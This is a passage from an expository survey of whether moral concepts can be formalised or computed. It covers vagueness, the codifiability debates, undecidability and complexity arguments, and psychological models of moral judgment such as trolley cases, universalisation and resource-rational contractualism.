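| The split is fair at 2 extra hours | 0.5 | Neither | 0.5 |
| It is either fair or not fair at 2 extra hours | 0.5 | True | 1 |
| It is fair at 2½ extra hours but not at 2 | 0.25 | False | 0 |

The last sentence should be plainly false, since a split can't become fairer because Ana did more unpaid work. The usual rule in fuzzy logic gives "A and B" the lower of the two parts' degrees of truth. It ignores the connection between the parts, so the sentence gets a degree of 0.25. Supervaluation also has an odd result. Every sharpening has an exact point at which the split stops being fair, so it is true that such a point exists, although it isn't true of any particular point that the split stops being fair there.

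Probabilities are the most useful for making decisions. If approving an unfair split is three times as bad as rejecting a fair one, we should approve a split only if it has more than a 75% chance of being fair, which here means fewer than one and a half extra hours. Supervaluation alone doesn't determine what to do in a borderline case. This can be a drawback for a judge who has to decide, but it is accurate if nothing settles the matter.

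### Where the numbers come from

Ordinary usage doesn't make the statement "an equal split is fair" exactly 0.5 true. One could ask people to rate how fair the split is, but an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half are certain it is fair and half are certain it isn't. Using only the order of the ratings may be better, since people can often tell which of two splits is fairer without being able to say by how much.

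It is clearer where probabilities come from if they describe how people use language. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman have modelled words like "tall" by assuming that listeners are uncertain about the cut-off, and experimenters can compare such a model with what people say. But if 70% of people call a split fair, it doesn't follow that the split has a 70% chance of being fair. A probability that it really is fair requires something to be uncertain about. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think vague words have exact cut-offs that we can't discover. People who reject this can still divide their confidence between rival definitions, but they can't use a survey to determine how they should divide it.

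Supervaluation needs no such weights, but it needs a list of acceptable sharpenings, and the limits of that list are vague too. For example, it is unclear whether the list should include a cut-off of 55 minutes. Still, people may agree that certain cut-offs are acceptable without agreeing on how likely each one is, so this method seems to require the fewest arbitrary numbers.

The same approach could improve the definition of blame. We could consider every value of N from 10 to 100 instead of choosing one. Ana's degree of blame is then between 0.32 and 0.46. Suppose someone else had the same options at the same costs, but with half the risk of breakage in each case. Their degree of blame is half of hers for every value of N, so Ana is definitely more to blame, even though neither has an exact score. Similarly, an act that is harmful on every reasonable default is definitely harmful.

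This works less well for fairness in prediction. If calibration and equal error rates were both acceptable sharpenings of "fair", no imperfect test would be definitely fair when base rates differ. But someone who thinks equal error rates are essential thinks calibration alone is the wrong definition, so calling such a test a borderline case would misdescribe the disagreement.

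## Do any arguments show that morality cannot be codified or computed?

The definitions and logical systems described so far all leave something to human judgment, such as the default in a definition of harm or the scores in a principle about driving. Some philosophers think further work could never change this because morality is uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of principles captures what is right and wrong in every case. Others argue that computers could not reliably work out what morality requires, no matter how people supply the principles.

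### McDowell on kindness and rules

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that kindness takes more than being gentle with people's feelings. Sometimes a plan will upset one person, but what matters is that another has a right to it. A truly kind person must be able to tell when this is so, which requires sensitivity to fairness and, by the same reasoning, to everything else that matters morally. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single ability to see what a situation requires.

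McDowell finds it implausible that this ability consists in knowing a set of principles and deducing from them what to do once the facts are known. He thinks that however carefully someone wrote out their moral views as rules, they would eventually meet a case in which applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong. They need not have changed their mind, because the rules may never have captured their views. For example, the rule "Never break a vase" seems wrong when a vase stands between injured people and the equipment they need.

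The obvious objection is that moral judgment would then be irrational. As Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025) explain in *Can Machines Act Ethically?*, rationality requires consistency, and we normally assume that people act consistently by following a general rule. McDowell answers with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, and insists that she is doing the same as before. Her numbers up to 1000 fit both the intended rule and the rule "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4". A fuller instruction might not help, since she could misunderstand that too, and a rule for interpreting rules would itself need interpreting.

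McDowell accepts that most people will write 1002 after 1000. He argues that they agree because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and that no rule could replace this sense. If it is enough for consistency in arithmetic, it is enough in ethics, so moral judgments can be consistent without a formula behind them. He says something similar about learning. Children are told what to do in a few cases, with some explanation, and then judge new ones for themselves. He finds this remarkable, but thinks it would be at least as remarkable if they had guessed a universal formula that nobody had told them.

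The example from Wittgenstein removes an objection to uncodifiability, but it isn't evidence that morality is uncodifiable. Anyone can state the rule for adding 2, and a pocket calculator can be programmed to add 2. If a practice were uncodifiable whenever its rules didn't fix their own application, arithmetic would be uncodifiable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that followers of Kant could accept this result, since it would put their principle on a par with the basic rules of logic. Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* discusses a related reply by the philosophers Onora O'Neill and Roger Crisp, who say that every principle is somewhat indeterminate and takes judgment to apply, and that people who believe in principles can accept this.

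The remaining argument is McDowell's prediction that counterexamples to any moral code will keep turning up. Experience with simple rules supports this, but he doesn't prove that a code would keep growing forever if it gained an exception for each counterexample. The fact that people often just see what to do doesn't show that morality can't be codified either, since they also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, and grammar may still have rules.

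### Dancy on reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy bases his argument for particularism, the view that morality is not a matter of principles, on holism about reasons. According to holism, any feature that counts in favour of an act in one case could count against it, or not count at all, in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but in another setting it may be a reason to keep quiet, and if the remark is also offensive, its being funny may count for nothing.

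In 1930, W. D. Ross had already rejected exceptionless principles about what to do overall. He listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises and making up for past wrongs, and held that each always counts for something, even when a weightier duty overrides it. Dancy also rejects the claim that these duties always count. In his view, no feature is bound to count in favour of an act, so any principle saying that one always does is false.

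The best reply is that a principle can include the conditions on which a reason depends. For example, a principle might say that a remark's being funny is a reason to make it if the audience would enjoy it and it isn't offensive. This lets the relevance of humour vary from case to case. Horty's default rules formalise the same idea by allowing one reason to cancel another. Kant may have held a similar view, that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only if it is compatible with the moral law.

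Dancy answers that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents", since nothing about reasons would lead us to expect a finite list of conditions to cover every case. His opponents reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that pleasure is good except when it is malicious. Holism therefore doesn't settle whether morality can be codified, and a particularist needs a further argument that the list of conditions never ends.

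Furlan argues that finite principles could not capture every combination of non-moral facts, because there are potentially infinitely many. But a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases. For example, the rule "A number is even if it ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" correctly sorts all the whole numbers.

A counting argument supports a weaker conclusion, that most ways of dividing cases into right and wrong follow no finite rule. Suppose we number every possible case 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each way of dividing the cases is then an endless string of yeses and noes. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all such strings. We could in principle list all finite rules in order of length, so they can match only a small share of the strings. But the divisions that follow no rule include all the haphazard ones, and few people think the line between right and wrong is haphazard.

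Selim Berker argues that particularists can't explain what it means for a reason to count in favour of an act, because they deny that any finite formula describes how reasons combine. Suppose reasons combine by addition, and a remark's humour is worth 2 and the hurt it would cause is worth −3. The total is −1, so you shouldn't make the remark, and saying that the humour counts in favour of making it means that the humour raises the total. Reasons might combine in some other way, but if particularists accept any finite formula, they are committed to many exceptionless principles. A particularist could perhaps reply that a good judge simply recognises what counts in favour of an act, but this doesn't explain how that recognition leads to a verdict.

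The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a more cautious kind of particularism, which allows that some moral principles may exist but holds that moral thinking doesn't depend on them and that a morally sensitive person could do without them. This view is easier to defend, but it is no obstacle to formalising morality. A formula might give the right verdicts even if good judges never think of it, just as a physicist's equation describes the path of a ball caught by a player who knows no physics.

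### Must there be a pattern to learn?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that there must be a connection between moral terms and ordinary descriptions, and that it must be possible in principle to state it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn a word like "right" from a finite number of examples and go on to apply it to cases they have never met.
2. They could not do this unless the examples had something in common that they had picked up. Otherwise they would be applying the word at random, and calling an act right would mean nothing different from calling it wrong.
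3. Whether an act is right depends on its non-moral features, since two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way.
4. So right acts share a pattern in their non-moral features, even if it is hard to state.

Moral concepts have been compared to the word "game". It is difficult to say what all games have in common, but people who have seen enough of them can usually tell whether something new is a game, so they must have learned a pattern.

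Particularists usually accept that moral terms have a pattern but deny that anyone could state it in non-moral terms. One act is kind because a friend needed company, another because a stranger wanted to be left alone. These are ordinary facts, but on this view kind acts have nothing in common except that they are kind, and someone without the concept could not pick them out. Furlan draws a comparison with art, where a critic can explain why a painting is beautiful by pointing to its proportions, although no list of such features would cover everything beautiful. He adds that a pattern can have exceptions. For example, we can learn that nearly all crows are black without concluding that the next one must be. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, also concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling reason to think that moral terms have a non-moral pattern.

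This answer shows that the pattern may not be short or simple, but it leaves open whether some finite description exists. People are finite too, so if a woman's verdicts depend only on the state of her brain and what she hears about a case, a complete description of her brain and the laws governing it would be an enormous finite rule for predicting them, apart from any element of chance. The rule would reproduce her mistakes, and philosophers on both sides would refuse to call it a moral principle because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would not explain why any act was right.

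The pattern argument therefore supports modelling moral judgment better than it supports the existence of moral principles. Its first step is also open to doubt, because people who learned the same words from similar examples still disagree about euthanasia. The pattern they share may hold for familiar cases but not for new ones.

### Nonexistent, unusable or undiscovered

People who say that morality can't be codified may mean that no finite set of principles captures it, that any set that does is too long to use, or that nobody has found such a set. These claims need different evidence.

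When particularists say that morality cannot be codified, they usually mean that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for all the moral truths, which is how Berker describes their view in *Particular Reasons*. They can hold this without giving up principles altogether. Richard Holton describes a view on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. None of the arguments from McDowell, Dancy or Furlan establishes that such a finite set is impossible, and the pattern argument doesn't establish that one exists.

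It is much more plausible that the principles would be too long to use. In medical ethics, some philosophers try to make principles more useful by adding detail. "Respect autonomy", for example, becomes a rule that when patients can no longer decide for themselves, doctors should follow the instructions they left while they could. Furlan objects that the result would resemble the United States tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages, and that single principles would run for pages.

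How long a moral code must be depends on how the relevant features interact. Thirty yes-or-no features can combine in 2³⁰ ways, which is more than a billion. A list of 30 weights covers every combination if each feature always has the same weight, but the code needs over a billion entries if every combination needs its own verdict. If Dancy is right that reasons often depend on context, the length will probably be somewhere in between.

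But a code that is too long for people to use could still be correct. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that the case for uncodifiability shows only that human beings are limited in the principles they can formulate. A principle can also explain success without helping much to achieve it. "Buy low and sell high" describes what successful investors do, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to someone deciding what to buy today. Length is also less of a problem for a computer, which can check a million exceptions in well under a second.

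The easiest claim to support is that nobody has found an agreed set of moral principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that brilliant philosophers have searched for one throughout the history of the subject without reaching wide agreement, and gives this as a main motive for particularism. This failure is some evidence that there is nothing to find, but we would also expect it if the principles were very long, or if people disagreed about the cases they used to test them. *Can Morality Be Codified* argues that four types of theory fail to codify morality and concludes that no true and coherent set of principles does so, but a fifth type might succeed even if those four fail.

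Many attempts to formalise a moral concept are unaffected by any of the three claims. For example, Ana and Ben can write an exact rule for sharing next season's earnings without having a principle that answers every moral question.

### The halting problem

If a computer program can give the right moral verdict in every case, then morality is codifiable, because a program is a finite list of instructions. But morality could be codifiable without being computable, because there are exact rules that no general procedure can apply.

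The standard example comes from Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, we could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. If we give the contrary program its own text, whichever answer the checker gives about it will be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

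Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses this result against machines that learn their moral principles from data. He describes a military drone that has decided to strike an air base when civilians suddenly gather beside the target. The drone has to reconsider, using its commitments to destroy military targets, limit collateral damage and obey international law. If the calculation never ends, the drone will carry out the strike it had already planned. Passamonti argues that, by Turing's theorem, no "Moral Checking Machine" could guarantee that the drone will reach a new decision. He thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time, so he concludes that the drone isn't one.

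The conclusion doesn't follow. Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but it is often easy to prove that a particular program will. For example, a program that scores ten options and picks the highest will stop after scoring the tenth. Passamonti says his argument covers neural networks, but a standard network performs a fixed number of calculations on each input, so its designers know in advance that it will finish.

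Engineers can also put a time limit on a program that reasons for longer. They could build the drone to abandon its strike unless it reaches a decision within two seconds. Anyone could then check whether it would decide in time by running the program for that long. The danger in Passamonti's example comes from designing the drone to strike by default.

Passamonti could reply that a drone which gives up when its time runs out hasn't made a moral decision, but people run out of time as well. He assumes, without giving evidence, that a human operator would always decide, if only to continue with the current plan. People sometimes freeze, so if a single failure to decide disqualifies a machine, it should disqualify people too. The drawback of a time limit is that the answer it guarantees may not be a good one.

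Undecidability is a more serious problem for rules about an unlimited future. The rule "never run a program that will ever delete Ben's files" is exact, but no procedure can apply it correctly to every program. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable. To find out whether any harmless program stops, we would add an instruction at the end to delete Ben's files, then use the procedure to check whether the new program will ever delete them. It will do so exactly when the original program stops.

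We can deal with this by using a stricter rule, such as running only programs that someone has proved safe, which means rejecting some harmless ones. Or we can ask only whether the program will delete the files in its first million steps, which we can check by simulating those steps. Most moral decisions involve a limited number of options and a limited time to choose, so the practical question is usually how long the calculation would take.

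### How hard are moral theories to compute?

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, studies this question and introduces it with the example of choosing from a salad bar with 30 ingredients. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but taste terrible together, so tasting each ingredient separately isn't enough to find the best salad. To be sure of finding it, you would have to consider all 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take 34 years at one per second. With 100 ingredients, even a computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years.

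Moral choices can have the same structure. A charity might be considering 30 projects that would each do good alone, but two of them would compete for the same few nurses. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. Choosing the best salad is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for many other problems for which nobody has found one.

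Stenseke finds difficulties of this kind in all three main families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, so they have to compare possible plans, work out uncertain causes and effects, and allow for a changing world that they can only partly observe. With ten possible acts at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans to compare. Following duties is often easier when the rules are simple, but it becomes harder when the rules are very general, when their results depend on what others do, or when it requires logical inference, where some questions are undecidable. Virtue theorists emphasise character acquired through experience, but this learning can also be intractable because of how much experience a learner may need. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

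The results concern the worst case. They mean that no known method quickly finds the best solution to every version of a problem, but many versions may still be easy. If the charity's projects don't affect each other, it can consider them one at a time and make 30 judgments instead of a billion. Businesses regularly solve large scheduling and delivery problems that are NP-hard in general, often by accepting a solution that is close to the best. For some problems, though, even getting close is NP-hard.

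The same limits apply to people, as Stenseke emphasises. If people are obliged to do only what they can, a theory that requires them to find the best plan in every situation is too demanding. Many utilitarians accept that their principle is a poor guide to daily decisions, and recommend simpler rules for those. They regard the principle as an account of what makes acts right. Intractability is no objection to such an account, because an option can be the best of a billion even if nobody can find it.

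These results are also not evidence that morality can't be formalised. Proving that a moral problem is hard to compute requires stating it exactly, so anyone who accepts Stenseke's results must accept that at least some versions of these theories can be stated exactly.

### Bounded Morality

If agents can't always work out the best thing to do, it matters how they use their time and computing power. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, propose a formal way to study this. They represent a moral situation as a network of people or other entities that affect one another, together with a welfare function that assigns a value to each state of the network. The value of an act is the total welfare that follows from it, with later welfare counting for less.

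An agent with limited resources can simplify this problem by reducing breadth or depth. Breadth is the number of entities or groups the agent considers separately, plus the number of connections between them. Depth is the number of steps ahead it looks. Regret is the difference in value between the best act and the one the agent chooses.

In the paper's main example, a moderator wants to reduce polarisation in an online network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. There are six connections between the five people, so the full breadth is 11. The moderator can penalise only the extremists or penalise the connector as well. The table shows the value of each choice, and values closer to zero are better.

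| Steps considered | Penalise the extremists | Penalise the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Penalising the connector quickly stops polarisation from spreading, so a moderator who looks two steps ahead prefers it. But it causes resentment, which slowly spreads through the connector to everyone else. In the long run, penalising only the extremists is better, so the short-sighted moderator's regret is about 0.32. A moderator who groups the connector with the extremists has to treat all three alike and has the same regret, however far ahead she looks.

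With a fixed amount of computation, an agent that considers more people and connections (breadth) can't look as many steps ahead (depth). In the simplest version of the paper's formula, the computation needed is the breadth multiplied by one more than the depth. With a limit of 121, an agent can consider 11 people and connections ten steps ahead, or 40 only two steps ahead. The formula deliberately leaves out the computation needed to search through many possible plans, which is a large part of the difficulty that Stenseke describes.

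Kanwal and colleagues interpret the main moral theories as ways of coping with such limits. A utilitarian adds up welfare over many people and looks a moderate distance ahead. Someone who follows strict rules shortens the search by excluding some acts from the start. A contractualist, who asks whether an act can be justified to each person affected, considers fewer people but thinks further ahead about what each could object to. A virtuous person acts on trained habits without looking ahead. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures, and suggest that people who share the same values may still disagree because they use their limited resources differently.

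This seems right about some disagreements. Two doctors who both want to save as many lives as possible may disagree because only one has thought about how a treatment affects people outside the hospital. But it can't explain every disagreement, because the framework assumes a fixed welfare function and defines regret as falling short of its maximum. Under that framework, a rule against lying is a shortcut to greater welfare, whereas a follower of Kant thinks lying is wrong even when it would increase welfare. Ana and Ben's dispute involves two people and $210, and both have the time and information to work out what each proposal would give them. Kanwal and colleagues accept that people can also disagree about welfare itself, and they don't claim to identify the correct welfare function.

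The moderation example has the same limitation. In the model, penalising the connector is a mistake only because of the resentment it causes later. Someone who thinks it unjust to penalise people for their contacts would object to the penalty even if nobody resented it, and looking further ahead would not change their mind.

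## Can a computational model reproduce how people judge right and wrong?

Kanwal and colleagues describe how an agent with limited computing power might make moral decisions. Psychologists study how people make such decisions, and some have tried to specify the process precisely enough for a computer to reproduce it.

Awad and colleagues base their programme, computational ethics, on the neuroscientist David Marr's work on vision. Marr treated seeing as a procedure that turns one kind of information, such as a pattern of light, into another, such as a description of objects. Engineers used this approach to build machines that recognise street signs, and their work in turn suggested new ideas about how people see. Awad and colleagues hope for a similar exchange in ethics. Researchers would write both moral theories and people's intuitions as procedures, compare the two, and revise whichever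 seemed mistaken. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium.

Suppose a hospital network wants a program to allocate donated kidneys. Its designers could start by maximising the number of transplants, but several allocations may reach the same maximum with different recipients. The designers break ties in favour of patients in better general health. Testing shows that this disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more additional illnesses. The original principles didn't address this, so the designers add a correction, then keep testing and revising until the principles fit the judgments they are prepared to stand by.

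One weakness of the comparison with vision is that anyone can look at a stop sign to see whether a program has mistaken it for a tree, but there is no such check when a principle about kidneys conflicts with an intuition. The method doesn't determine which of the two to revise, so two teams could start from the same data and end up with different principles, each fitting that team's own revised judgments. The programme is more defensible as a description of human judgment, because there the data can show that a model is wrong.

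### A grammar of moral judgment

The legal scholar John Mikhail proposed that people judge actions with an unconscious moral grammar. English speakers hear that "the red big bus" is wrong, but few could state the rule it breaks. Mikhail thinks people also apply moral rules they can't state, and that part of this ability is innate, as the linguist Noam Chomsky argued for language.

A story about a runaway trolley usually doesn't label anything as a means or a side effect, so on Mikhail's account the mind has to infer this. It puts the events in order, identifies causes, marks effects as good or bad, and separates what the person intends from what they merely foresee. It also classifies parts of the action under concepts such as battery, roughly touching someone without their consent. It then applies rules that forbid intentional killing and battery but, following the doctrine of double effect,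 can allow a harm that is only a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord programmed this doctrine as a principle for machines, while Mikhail offers it as a description of how people think.

In 2007, Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues published the answers of thousands of internet users to four trolley cases. Each involved killing one man to save five people.

| Case | Hitting the man is | Said it was permissible |
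|---|---|---|
| Switch the trolley to a side track where he is standing | a side effect | 85% |
| Push him into its path | a means | 12% |
| Switch it to a loop, where hitting him stops it | a means | 56% |
| Switch it to a loop, where a heavy object behind him stops it | a side effect | 72% |

The two loop cases are the best test, because the physical action is the same in both. The difference of 16 percentage points is in the direction Mikhail predicted. But if a ban on using people as a means explained most of these judgments, the third figure should be close to the second. It is more than four times as high, so something else about pushing matters. Levine and colleagues list bodily contact among the features that affect such judgments. A grammar could include contact, but it would then go beyond the doctrine of double effect.

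Most participants who judged switching and pushing differently could not give an adequate reason for the difference, as one would expect if they were using a rule unconsciously. A later study of 70,000 people in 42 countries found that people accepted ordinary switching most readily, then the loop, then pushing, in every country. This shared order makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one culture's teaching, but people everywhere could learn similar rules from similar experiences, so the rules need not be innate.

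### "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

The distinction between means and side effects doesn't explain why people object to acts that are harmless on their own, such as dropping one sweet wrapper. Suppose a lake can withstand five people using a powerful new fishing hook, but any more would wipe out the fish. One fisherman wants to use it, and he will be the only one who does. If two others also want to use it, all three could do so safely, but if fifteen others want to, the fish would disappear if they all did. His own use of the hook does no harm in either case, and no existing rule covers it.

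Sydney Levine and colleagues used a story of this kind in a study published in 2020. They proposed that people judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, which they call universalisation. Participants found the same act less acceptable when more people were interested in doing it, whereas a model that considers only the act's own consequences would predict no difference. Children showed a similar pattern to the other participants.

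Counting only the people who would want to do something avoids the well-known problem of condemning those who train as dentists because nobody would grow food if everyone did. Few people want to be dentists, so the test permits it. In Olson's formalisation of Kant's test, a maxim fails if universal adoption would defeat its own purpose, whereas here an act fails if the results would be bad. Both tests depend on how one describes the act. "Use the hook" fails if sixteen people want to, but "use the hook if fewer than five others do" passes. A complete model would have to predict which description people choose.

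### Would the neighbour have agreed?

A second experiment, which appeared in 2024, concerned permission. Someone can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue, but the neighbour is away and can't be contacted. Suppose the sum is a million dollars. Three ways of judging the case give different results:

| Method | The painter keeps everything | The neighbour gets half |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule against interfering with other people's property | Wrong | Wrong |
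| Add up everyone's gains and losses | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Ask what the neighbour would have agreed to | Wrong | Acceptable |

Levine and colleagues report that the third method, which they call virtual bargaining, best fitted people's judgments. Participants accepted the painting if the neighbour got a large enough share. People often reason like this in ordinary life. When you are hungry, you might take a granola bar from a colleague's desk if you are sure she would say yes. Doctors treat unconscious patients on a similar presumption.

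A simpler rule, that one must not leave the owner worse off, would give the same verdicts in the table as virtual bargaining. Suppose repainting the house costs $5,000. A painter who hands over $10,000 and keeps $990,000 has left the neighbour better off, but the neighbour would probably have insisted on more. People should object to this division if they imagine a negotiation, but not if they only check for harm. Judgments of such intermediate offers are therefore the best test of which rule people use.

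### Trading civilians against soldiers

Many moral decisions are about how much of one good to give up for another. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested whether people make such trade-offs consistently. They asked 1,745 adults in the United States to consider a war that country A is certain to win. If A fights only the opposing army, many soldiers will die. If it bombs civilians, the war will end sooner and fewer soldiers will die. Participants said which combination of deaths felt morally right in 21 scenarios with different numbers. They then judged the same scenarios again, except that either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war.

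When choosing between sparing civilians and saving soldiers, 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once, and those who compromised did so in 58% of the scenarios that allowed it. This counts against the psychologist Joshua Greene's suggestion that people can't weigh the feeling that they must not harm bystanders against other values. If they can't, they should choose either to spare all the civilians or to save all the soldiers. The compromises also count against any moral grammar with an absolute ban on killing people as a means.

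Consistency is a stricter test. In one scenario, the choices include sparing 2 million civilians or saving 7 million soldiers. In another, they include saving 6 million soldiers or saving 2 million soldiers and 2 million civilians. If saving more lives is better, someone who spares the civilians in the first scenario and saves the 6 million soldiers in the second has contradicted herself. Her first choice ranks 2 million civilians above 7 million soldiers, and therefore above 6 million. Her second ranks 6 million soldiers at least as high as 2 million soldiers and 2 million civilians together, and therefore above the 2 million civilians alone.

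The 21 scenarios allow up to 152 contradictions of this kind, including longer chains. Simulated participants who answered at random made a median of 61. When neither side had wanted the war, 71% of real participants made none. Even among those who compromised, 59% made none, compared with 39% of simulated participants who were consistent except for one random slip.

Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a formula to the average answers. With one parameter rounded to 2, the rightness of sparing c civilians and saving s soldiers is

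√(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

where α is the weight on civilians. The average answers correspond to choosing the available combination with the highest value. Suppose 6 million soldiers are at risk, and killing 4 million civilians would save them all. The formula then gives these results:

| | α | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |
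| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |

This is an exact model of a moral judgment, and its results change sensibly with consent. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have an evolved system that ranks the available options by rightness and picks the best. They argue that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises, but always picking the midpoint would. Someone who always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers is choosing the option with the largest product of the two numbers, so apart from rounding, her choices would never conflict. This rule can't explain the average answers, because participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But it could explain some individuals' answers, so consistency alone is weaker evidence for the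 proposed system than it seems.

The test comes from economics, where researchers use it to study how people spend money. Passing it in a moral case may show a general ability to make trade-offs rather than one that evolved for moral dilemmas.

### Rules as cheap substitutes for agreement

Rules, trade-offs and imagined negotiations all seem to influence moral judgment. In an article published online in October 2024, Levine and colleagues try to unify them in a theory called resource-rational contractualism. They start from the idea that morality helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements that benefit everyone involved. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate, and Levine and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution to illustrate what rational people would agree to. But people can't negotiate every decision, so they use methods that take less effort and usually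 come close to what negotiation would produce.

People can save effort on the process of negotiation by imagining it or reusing an old agreement. They can also save effort on the terms by agreeing on a general standard instead of settling a single case.

| What the agreement covers | Negotiate | Imagine negotiating | Reuse an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case | Talk it through | Virtual bargaining | Follow a precedent |
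| How much each person's interests count | Bargain over the weights | Ask whether others would feel undervalued | Apply the usual weights |
| What people may do | Agree on a rule | Universalisation | Follow the rule |

In this theory, calculating welfare and following rules are both shortcuts for working out what people would have agreed to. Unlike a simple utilitarian account, the theory explains why people's concern for others can depend on their role. For example, a kindergarten teacher gives his pupils' needs great weight at work and much less when he visits his parents over the holidays. The change makes sense if he took on a duty to the children that applies only at school.

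The theory also predicts that people will put more effort into reconsidering a rule when a case is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they expect to gain from reopening the question. Early in the COVID pandemic, many people followed broad rules such as "wear a mask at all times". Later they worked out exceptions, such as removing a mask briefly to drink on a plane.

People should also be able to reason from a rule back to the interests behind it. Suppose a village lets everyone take unlimited water from a nearby well but only one bucket a week from a distant one. People who are pregnant or ill may take a bucket a day from the distant well. A visitor could guess that the distant water is scarce and better, and perhaps cleaner. Someone who understands why the rule exists can also judge when to make an exception. Levine and colleagues consider testing such inferences an important task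 for future work.

### Objections to the theory

In *What is Morality for?*, one of 27 commentaries the journal published on the article, Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue that contractualism may not be the only theory that can unify these methods. A utilitarian could also treat rules as approximations that save effort in working out what produces the most welfare. A rule such as "keep your promises" fits both accounts, so evidence that people follow rules to save effort doesn't favour either one. The house-painting experiment is more useful because agreement and total welfare lead to different verdicts in it.

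Lloyd makes the related complaint, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, that Levine and colleagues understate how many ordinary judgments their theory fails to explain, including those about beings who can't bargain, and overstate how many refute rival theories. Malter and Metcalfe found that people often called rational bargaining outcomes immoral, which is another difficulty for Levine and colleagues' theory.

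Other critics question the theory's account of how people choose between methods. Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, argues that computing capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use. Someone with plenty of time to think may still refuse to consider breaking a promise. Psychologists commenting on the theory add that people often stick to simple rules in life-and-death dilemmas, where the stakes should favour careful thought. They suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone makes a person look trustworthy. If so, people choose a method partly for what it reveals about them, and a model based only on the trade-off between effort and accuracy will predict the wrong choice.

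Kuhlmeier and Dunfield, in *The third axis*, think the theory should start earlier, with how people identify good partners before they bargain, because an agreement is of little use unless the other party is reliable. Adding this step would connect the theory to the models of reputation and partner choice, which explain how people come to trust each other but contain almost no reasoning about what to agree on.

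In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues reply that the commentaries helped clarify the theory's limitations, and they use them to revise it. Revision is a reasonable response to critics who want to add something, such as partner choice. Lieder and colleagues' objection is harder to meet this way, because a theory that absorbs every finding becomes harder to distinguish from its competitors.

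### How the mind might represent a contract

Two researchers at MIT and the University of Washington pointed out in a 2026 commentary that resource-rational contractualism is vague about what a contract is, even though the theory is built on contracts. They argue that a computational model needs to specify the format in which people store, combine and change agreements. Otherwise it can't predict, for example, when people will replace a list of special cases with a general rule.

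A computer program is an obvious candidate for formalising moral concepts, and software developers have already written agreements as code. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that carries out an agreement automatically. Its terms are exact, and nobody has to interpret them. But it can't adapt to situations its programmers didn't foresee, and such failures have cost millions of dollars.

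The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. When an investor withdrew money, the program sent it first and reduced the recorded balance afterwards. An attacker wrote code that requested another withdrawal each time money arrived, before the balance had changed, so ten requests on a balance of 100 would pay out 1,000. The attacker took ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million. The program had followed its instructions exactly, but hardly any investor would have said they had agreed to this. Most of the Ethereum community then adopted a changed version of the ledger that returned the money.

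The commentary therefore suggests that people represent agreements as probabilistic programs, in a "legalese-of-thought". Such a program has explicit parts that can be recombined, like clauses, but can also contain uncertain quantities and calculate their probabilities. For example, one clause might allow you to take a colleague's food if you are at least 80% sure she would agree.

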